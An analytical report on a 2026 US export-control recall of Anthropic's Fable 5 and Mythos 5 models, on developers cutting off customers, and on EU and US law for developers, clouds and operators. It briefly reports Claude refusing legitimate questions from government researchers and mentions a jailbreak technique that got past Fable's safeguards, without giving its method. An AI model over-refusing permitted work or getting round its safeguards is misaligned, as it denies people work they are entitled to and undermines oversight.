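The order was an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Such a letter tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where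 there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country.

The main legal dispute is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and gets an answer has received an export. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests the department didn't already have that power.

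Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. The government's best available reply is that access might amount to releasing the technology itself, because users could distil Fable without ever seeing its weights or source code. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

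Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. Members of Congress had already questioned the order in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

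Anthropic complied before any court could consider these arguments. This is hard to avoid if a recall has to happen within hours, but it makes the quality of the government's evidence more important. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It later tested Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios the response seemed out of proportion.

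A source familiar with the government's thinking gave a different explanation, telling Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's tests are good evidence against the claim that Amazon's researchers had unlocked something uniquely dangerous. But they don't settle whether Anthropic should have paused Fable for a few days while it checked, given that its largest cloud partner was worried.

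### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. His second letter left Fable's restrictions in place. The government lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the recall, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

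Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that Anthropic promised in exchange to find and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's new classifier for the technique in Amazon's report also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and Anthropic said it would restore access through the clouds as quickly as possible. The model returned to Amazon Bedrock the same day, at least in part. Classmethod, a company that resells Claude, reports in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that it got an answer from Fable at 15:50 Japan time (2:50 am in Washington). Requests through Bedrock's US routing worked, but those through its worldwide routing failed.

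### Windsurf and Cursor

Developers have also cut off popular apps for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding app. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users could still use Claude in the app with their own Anthropic keys.

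OpenAI gave Cursor, another coding app, much more time. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it planned to end the app's access to its models. SpaceX develops Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare.

After an app loses its account, its users may still be able to get the model elsewhere. A programmer who loses an OpenAI model in Cursor, for example, can buy it directly from OpenAI. Cutting off an account is therefore suitable for stopping a dangerous product, such as FoloToy's teddy bear, but much less suitable for stopping a dangerous user.

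Both decisions show that a developer can turn away a large app. They are weak evidence that a developer would do so to enforce safety rules, because Anthropic and OpenAI were each refusing to supply a competitor. A developer that cut off a popular independent app for misuse would lose revenue without holding back a competitor.

### What a sudden withdrawal costs

Banks and government agencies were among the customers that lost access to the Mythos-class models in June, according to the Miami Herald. Some had been using the models to find security flaws. A bank doing this would have had to stop or slow its search while criminals kept looking for flaws.

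How much disruption a cutoff causes depends on how the customer uses the model. A programmer can choose another model from a menu, but a hospital that uses one to sort urgent referrals needs staff who can take over at once. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the disruption could be greatest for companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model. Such software could have switched to Fable on Tuesday without anyone at the company deciding to, then lost access on Friday.

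Customers may have trouble recovering their losses. Under its terms for Bedrock, Anthropic accepts no liability when it suspends a customer for breaking the rules, and a government order would probably give it a stronger defence. A business that promised its own clients a working service could still owe them compensation.

The recall also made foreign customers worry about relying on American models. European and Canadian leaders objected that US rules could end their projects without warning (Martindale, 2026, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Within a day, the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and used the recall to promote it (aicentral, *Investor and Informant*). Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday.

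The share price reflects what investors expected and doesn't show whether customers switched to downloaded weights. But any that did would be using a model that nobody can withdraw. A government that withdraws hosted models often, or for weak reasons, could therefore have less control over how people use AI.

### Does a weaker model reduce the damage?

Anthropic left its other models running, so customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without signing a new contract. GitHub also kept every other Claude model in Copilot. Access to these models probably prevented most of the harm to ordinary coding and office work.

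However, switching was not always automatic, and Netlify's customers saw requests fail. The State of AI reported that elsewhere running sessions broke, while new requests quietly fell back to another model. A quiet switch keeps a service working, but a bank might not realise that a less capable model is now checking its code. Customers need to test the replacement beforehand and know when it is in use.

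A replacement model also has to lack whatever made the first one dangerous. Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable. If so, customers who switched lost little for that kind of work, but the recall did little to prevent misuse of the reported technique. If the government was right that Fable posed a special danger, the switch made people safer, but defenders lost a capability they couldn't replace.

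### Planning a rollback

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that before releasing a model, developers prepare to restrict or withdraw access to it. Their options would include restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning some uses and shutting the model down. The paper also recommends that developers and downstream users agree in advance that developers may take these steps.

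Companies already plan routine model retirements. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September and named a replacement for each, which gave customers a month to test the alternatives. In an emergency they might have an hour, so someone would need to have chosen and tested the replacement beforehand.

Anthropic published part of an emergency plan when Fable returned. It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to score jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Anthropic promised to begin putting preliminary safeguards in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It was also creating a team to watch for reports around the clock.

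Anthropic's post sets no deadline for a cloud to apply those safeguards or disable a model, and it doesn't name a replacement for each route. A fuller plan could have given Anthropic and the government something to agree on before the order arrived on 12 June. For example, Anthropic might have sent all security-related requests to a weaker model for a few days and left Fable available for everything else. That would have worked on Bedrock only if AWS had been ready to make the same change.

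## Can a developer enforce its rules against its largest customers?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because a government ordered it to. A developer that catches a large customer breaking its usage policy is usually under no such order, and must decide for itself whether to give up that customer's revenue. It may also depend on the customer for servers, sales or investment.

Most of the public figures on this dependence come from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its figures for 2026 cover only part of the year, and companies don't normally have such interim figures audited.

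### A few customers and three clouds

Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers together accounted for about 25%, and none accounted for more than 10%.

Press reports in 2025 named the coding apps Cursor and GitHub Copilot as Anthropic's biggest customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) attributes about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue to two clients "widely believed" to be SpaceX and Microsoft. SpaceX now owns Cursor and Microsoft owns GitHub, so these may be the same two customers, but the two clients' names are unconfirmed.

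Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, as Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) reported in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*. That was about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the half-year. The cloud bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest.

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a confidential draft of the filing, estimated that the clouds kept about 16 cents of each dollar in fees in 2025. They may now keep more. Anthropic's payments to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 35 cents for each dollar of cloud sales, though some of this may have gone to partners other than the clouds.

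Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted Anthropic's fixed computing bills with customers who can leave at any time. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* put the company's spending commitments at $895.4 billion, of which about $69.8 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and four quarters at that rate would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due that year.

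Anthropic could still survive the loss of a large customer. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand.

### Host, seller, investor, customer and rival

In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". They also supply Anthropic's computing power. The table uses figures that Alba and colleagues took from the filing, except for the ownership stakes, which Bloomberg calculated.

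| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells Claude through | Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS | Agent Platform | Foundry and GitHub Copilot |
| Least that Anthropic must spend on its computing | $110 billion through 2036 | $114.5 billion through 2033 | $44.9 billion |
| Invested in Anthropic | About $18 billion | About $23 billion | Amount not reported |
| Economic stake | About 9%, plus notes that could convert into another 11% | At least 6.6% | Not reported |

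Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic give them little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. A company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amazon and Google therefore have more influence as sellers and suppliers than as shareholders.

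Cloud providers could have considerable influence over Anthropic. The filing warns that moving to other computing providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", and that the clouds could favour their own AI models. According to Reuters, it also acknowledges that conflicts of interest could reduce Anthropic's access to computing power.

Suppose Anthropic concluded that AWS was overlooking misuse on Bedrock. Withdrawing Claude from all three clouds for a week would cost about $300 million in sales at early 2026 rates. Withdrawing it from Bedrock alone would cost less, but it would cut off thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong and damage relations with a company whose chips Anthropic needs.

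Anthropic can more easily set conditions before it supplies a new model. In June 2026, AWS changed its settings and contract terms to offer Fable 5. The clouds want each new model as soon as their rivals have it, which gives Anthropic bargaining power. But the condition that customers share their text with Anthropic lasted less than three months on Bedrock.

Cloud providers also have reasons to want the rules enforced. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, a low estimate in late 2026, Amazon's 9% stake is worth about $135 billion, and a scandal could wipe out part of that. Amazon also told US officials about the way around Fable's safeguards, even though it sold the model and owned part of the developer.

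### What a week's suspension costs

If a customer spends $4 billion a year with a developer, suspending it for a week would cost the developer about $77 million in revenue. A week's suspension of a customer that spends $50,000 a year would cost $962. Spending of $4 billion is realistic, since it is about 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The difference affects how much evidence a developer might want before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is misusing the model, *L* the developer's loss if it fails to act on real misuse, and *C* the cost of the suspension. A developer that considered only its own finances would suspend the customer if *p* × *L* exceeded *C*, or equivalently, if *p* exceeded *C*/*L*.

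| Customer's yearly spending | Cost of one week | Probability needed if *L* is $100 million | Probability needed if *L* is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $77 million | 77% | 7.7% |
| $10 million | $192,000 | 0.19% | 0.019% |
| $50,000 | $962 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

If inaction would cost the developer $100 million, it would suspend the small customer on almost any suspicion, but would want to be 77% sure before suspending the large one. If inaction would cost it only $50 million, it would not suspend the large customer even if it were certain. The harm to other people could be the same in every case.

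The $77 million is only a rough measure of the cost. The suspension frees some computing power, but Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it. The greater danger is that the customer leaves. A 10% chance of losing the customer for a year adds $400 million to the expected cost, about five times the cost of the week-long suspension.

Reputation, law and liability increase *L*. If a developer knew about misuse and ignored it, victims might sue, regulators might investigate and other customers might leave. The June recall, when Anthropic couldn't sell Fable to anyone for 18 days, also showed what can happen if a government loses patience with a developer. A large customer's misuse may do more damage and attract more attention, which would justify acting on weaker evidence.

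That last point doesn't apply if the culprit is one user of a large app. One person asking for malware is equally dangerous on an app with a thousand users and on one with 20 million, but suspending the larger app cuts off far more people.

A developer can reasonably want more evidence before cutting off millions of innocent people. It can also choose a less disruptive penalty, such as blocking one user or withdrawing one model. Developers will therefore probably give large customers more warnings and narrower penalties than small ones, and rarely suspend them completely.

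### The retreat on data retention

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable and Mythos tested its ability to enforce terms on many large customers at once. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that they could not opt out of the rule.

On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's launch, Reuters relayed a report in The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, one concern was that investigating flagged text could expose Microsoft's data to a rival.

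Microsoft was selling the same model to businesses through GitHub Copilot and Foundry, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* pointed out. This wasn't necessarily hypocritical, because its customers could decide for themselves whether to accept Anthropic's safety rule. But Microsoft was Anthropic's reseller, its competitor and a customer that objected to the rule.

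Banks, healthcare providers and law firms also had trouble accepting the rule. Anthropic talked with more than 100 enterprise customers, according to Willing. On 1 September, 12 weeks after the rule took effect, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and temporarily restored zero data retention for eligible businesses.

One interpretation is that Anthropic gave in to its customers. It changed course less than two weeks after OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention, and just before OpenAI released a competing model. It also did so before the replacement system was available.

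The other interpretation is that Anthropic found a better design. The new system still looks for patterns across many requests, and many customers have a legal or contractual duty to keep the text private. According to Anthropic, the enterprises it consulted generally understood the value of storing the data, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models on those terms. A strict rule may also catch less misuse if it drives companies to a competitor with weaker monitoring.

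Anthropic's sales figures show no sign that it was desperate. Its revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, and the retention rule was in force for most of that time. Mowshowitz considered this growth slow for Anthropic and partly blamed the rule, along with unpopular versions of Opus and a strong new OpenAI model.

The design can be defended on its merits, but commercial pressure better explains the timing. If Anthropic had been concerned only with security, it could have kept the old rule until the new system was working. Anthropic did keep some control by limiting the exemption to customers it had approved. Nobody had accused these customers of misuse, so the episode shows how they can influence a rule without having broken it, but not whether Anthropic would punish a customer that did break one.

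### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic was less willing to compromise with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. It had relaxed some of its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The account below comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

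In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, which would prevent developers from forbidding any use the law allowed. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

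The department could also forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it, which gave it leverage beyond its own spending. A contractor might drop Claude from those projects even if it had no objection to Anthropic's rules. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reported that the department had asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products.

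Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the department, by two votes to one |
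| Why the court thought the department acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The appeals court held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", though it accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also decided that the department's failure to follow the required procedure before excluding Anthropic had not changed the outcome.

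Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If the majority is right, a developer that openly tells the department what its model won't do, and enforces those limits, can lose business from both the department and its contractors.

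Any customer may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, and a military has good reason to avoid software that might stop working during an operation, so the department could have declined to renew its contracts. Anthropic objects to the extra penalty. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

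The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In the meantime, the California ruling blocks the broader designation, but the department can still exclude Claude from its own work. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

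### What Anthropic could see and stop in classified use

Anthropic seems to have had little control over Claude once the department was running it. The government abandoned its original claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If Anthropic couldn't access the deployed model, it presumably couldn't monitor the model's traffic or switch it off either.

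A contractor can add another layer between a developer and its users. Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced in November 2024 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through AWS. An analyst would use Claude through Palantir's software, on AWS's servers, to work with secrets that most Anthropic staff are not cleared to see.

Anthropic learned of one potential operation in advance and objected that it would violate Claude's terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) does not explain how Anthropic found out. Someone may have told it, but relying on that is a poor substitute for monitoring, because officials who expect an objection have a reason not to tell the company.

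This left Anthropic with two main ways to enforce its limits: the contract and the model's own refusals. The court treated both as evidence against the company. It cited the objection to the operation and an incident in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had already fixed those refusals. The court also noted that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change its behaviour through updates.

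Anthropic never agreed to "any lawful use". But it couldn't both enforce its rules on the department and keep it as a customer, and the department could still buy from a developer with fewer objections.

### Are large customers easier to hold to account?

In other ways, large customers are the easiest to police. About 250 companies each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to 30 September, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so assigning a compliance officer to each of the top 250 would take less than 5% of its staff.

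A very large customer can't easily disappear and return under another name, as the resellers with thousands of false accounts did. It has executives to question, a reputation to protect and often a regulator of its own. It may also fear suspension. ITPro cites a Zapier poll of 500 US executives in which 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier sells automation software and benefits from such worries, but the result suggests that developers and their customers depend on each other.

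This argument is strongest when the customer itself misuses the model, for example by building a product that breaks the rules. It is weaker when the customer's users misuse it, because Anthropic can know a great deal about SpaceX or Microsoft but nothing about a programmer using Cursor or Copilot. It also depends on how the customer gets access to the model. Anthropic can appoint a compliance officer for a large Bedrock customer, but that officer won't be able to read the customer's prompts.

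Public cases are poor evidence of how often developers discipline their largest customers. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy became news because a consumer group had already exposed the toy. If a developer found misuse at a company that paid it billions, it could call the chief executive, demand the removal of a user or feature, and settle the matter privately. The public would also hear nothing if the developer decided the customer was too valuable to confront.

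## What does the law require of each party in the chain?

A developer that finds misuse at a large customer can settle the matter privately unless a law requires it to report what it found. The European Union's AI Act now requires some reports from developers of the most powerful models. It places fewer duties on operators and barely addresses clouds that host somebody else's model. American state laws also focus on developers. Privacy law applies to every company that handles the text, requiring them to report some leaks but also limiting what they may read.

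### The developer's duties in Europe

Under the AI Act, a company like Anthropic or OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company becomes a provider when it develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. First offering the model through an API or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market, so Anthropic would have a provider's duties even if it sold Claude in Europe only through Bedrock.

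The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026, requires a developer to document how it trained and tested the model and to show this documentation to the authorities on request. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, along with the model's acceptable use policy. Article 53 doesn't require an operator to tell the developer who its users are or what they have done.

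Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks from its use, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

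These duties are hard to carry out on Bedrock. Anthropic has to track serious incidents involving Claude, but AWS holds whatever record exists of the prompts. Anthropic also has to ensure the security of the model's physical infrastructure, which belongs to AWS. Neither article gives the developer a right to see the host's traffic, so Anthropic depends on its private contract with AWS for whatever it needs.

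The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), it can request information, require a developer to reduce a risk, order a recall and impose fines. Article 101 of the Act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025.

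A European recall could have the same problem as the American order of June 2026, because Article 93 of the Act directs such measures at the model's provider, which may not run the servers.

### Operators, and how their role can change

An operator that builds an app on a model is a "downstream provider", because it provides an AI system that contains the model. A business that uses an AI system in its work is a "deployer". bunq is probably both, since it built Finn and uses it to serve customers. It must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't have to tell them whose AI it is.

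If the developer withholds the information required by Article 53, the operator can complain to the European Commission through the channel described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The operator has to identify itself, although the Commission promises confidentiality. The channel covers only model developers' duties, so an operator can't use it to complain that a cloud failed to pass on a warning about misuse.

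Operators rarely take on the developer's duties. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the operator would have to use more than 10²⁵, which is the threshold for systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a company's own examples) takes far less.

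The test measures only training, so removing safeguards doesn't count. A customer that gets Microsoft's permission to turn off the content filters on an OpenAI model does no training, so it doesn't become the model's provider. Yet turning off the filters could make misuse much easier than a great deal of extra training would.

Operators have more duties when a system is "high-risk", a category that includes many uses in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents to the provider immediately. Under draft guidance, "immediately" meant within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

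These are the Act's closest equivalents to the three powers of seeing, enforcing and cutting off, but they don't apply yet. The July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then, under Article 26 the deployer reports to the app's provider, which may be two companies away from the model's developer.

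A business can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply documentation, information about the known ways the system fails, and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will presumably write that restriction into their terms.

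### Where a cloud fits

The AI Act was written for cases where a developer supplies a model to an operator under a contract between the two. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that this leaves no obvious place for Bedrock, Azure or Google's Model Garden. A cloud could have any of four roles under the Act, but each presents difficulties.

| Possible role | Why it might fit | Why it might not |
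|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | The cloud offers the model to customers | The developer already placed it on the market, and a host can't document training that it didn't do |
| Distributor | The cloud makes the model available in the EU | The distributor rules are mainly about AI systems, and clouds mostly offer models |
| Provider of an AI system | The cloud runs the model and sells access through its own API | Customers choose the model by the developer's name and build the system themselves |
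| Supplier to a high-risk system | The operator's product can't work without the cloud | The developer could be the supplier instead |

The Commission's guidelines count against the first of these. According to the Future of Life Institute, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. But a repository only stores files for others to download, whereas AWS runs Claude, screens requests and bills the customer. Meyers and colleagues also think it would be strange to regulate a repository and a commercial cloud the same way.

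IONOS, a German cloud company, hosts models whose weights anyone can download. In its document *European Union AI Act*, IONOS calls itself the provider of an AI system, whether or not it has changed the models, because it runs them on its own infrastructure and sells the service under its own name. By that reasoning, AWS would also be the provider of an AI system and would have to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. But IONOS's view doesn't bind AWS or a court, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

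The July amendments slightly clarified the fourth role. Article 25 already required the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on information and technical access, and the list of covered supplies now includes an "AI model". For Claude on Bedrock, the supplier could be Anthropic, AWS or both.

Meyers and colleagues recommend that legislators require every company to share what the others need to deal with harm after a product's release, rather than fix each company's role in detail. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, which is some reason for caution, since loosely defined roles may suit large hosts. But the proposal would also require hosts to share information, which they aren't clearly required to do now. Meyers and colleagues also identify a gap in the Act that affects operators too. When a model falls below the systemic-risk level, its developer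 and the companies using it don't have to tell each other about serious incidents.

Resellers are in much the same position as clouds. A reseller that sells access under its own brand might, on IONOS's reasoning, be the provider of an AI system. If the developer has explicitly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway takes on the developer's duties. Such rules can affect an established business, but many unauthorised resellers hide who runs them, so a regulator would first have to find out who the operators are.

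### Renting chips and calling a model

American proposals about clouds mostly concern customers who rent chips. These customers run their own software on the cloud's processors and can train their own models there, while a customer who calls a hosted model gets only the model's answers. Current and proposed laws may treat the two differently, even when both use the same kind of chip in the same data centre.

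Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that reportedly used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. US rules restrict selling such chips to China, but Tan says renting them out remotely is legal, even from a data centre in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, doesn't consider cloud computing services to be exports.

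In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The American companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in January 2025. In May 2026, Tan reviewed American attempts to restrict cloud access and treated identity checks as something future controls would need, so the proposal was probably still not binding in December 2026.

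Even a final rule might not have covered Claude on Bedrock. The proposal applied to services on which customers can run software that the provider hasn't chosen in advance, whereas the provider chooses which models it hosts. In practice, a cloud would probably have checked the whole account, since a customer may use the same account to run its own choice of software and to use hosted models.

The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the export-control office power over remote use, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. As of 30 July, it was still waiting for a Senate vote, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), which suggests that Congress might also attach it to the annual defence bill. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. Passing the act wouldn't restrict anyone immediately, because the office would still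 have to write rules on which items, countries and users to cover.

It is unclear whether those rules could cover a prompt to a hosted model. Freshfields describes remote access as a foreign person using an item under US jurisdiction over a network from another location. Under export law, "items" include software and technology as well as chips, so the definition might fit someone in Shanghai who sends a question to Claude hosted in Virginia. But the sponsors say they are targeting computing power. The Senate version also covers only "cloud infrastructure services", a definition that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes as too narrow.

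| | Renting chips | Calling a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer controls | The software that runs on the chips | The prompts and some settings |
| US export rules | Generally allow it | Generally allow it; the June 2026 order treated it as an export until the government lifted the controls |
| January 2024 identity proposal | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Remote Access Security Act | Main target | Unclear |

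If the United States restricted remote access, clouds would have to do most of the checking. Tan expects them to have trouble with shell companies, disguised network addresses and customers who split their work among several data centres. Resellers use similar methods to get round Anthropic's ban on China. A cloud that rents out chips also has less information to work with, because clouds generally say they don't monitor what customers run.

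Tan also gives a reason to leave access open. US surveillance law lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese company that moves its work off their servers becomes harder to watch.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

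SB 53 doesn't apply to a cloud provider just because it hosts a large model, or to an operator just because it builds an app on one. Google has duties under the law because it trained Gemini, and offering Claude adds none. There is some doubt about whether the law covers companies that adapt a large model, because its count of computing operations includes later fine-tuning.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, also applies to large developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. But a developer can report only incidents it knows about, and these laws don't require AWS to tell Anthropic what it has seen on Bedrock. Illinois's SB 315 raises the same question of whom the law should cover. Hosts and operators are left out if a law applies only to whoever trained the model, but would be included if it applied to whoever offers it.

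### Privacy law as a limit on monitoring

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A hospital that sends patients' notes to a hosted model is normally the controller. The app's maker, the host and sometimes the developer are processors.

Monitoring for misuse complicates this arrangement. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself what to use the data for becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. If Anthropic stores a hospital's prompts for 30 days to protect the public from misuse of Claude, that purpose looks more like Anthropic's than the hospital's. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis, but health data also requires one of a short list of exceptions.

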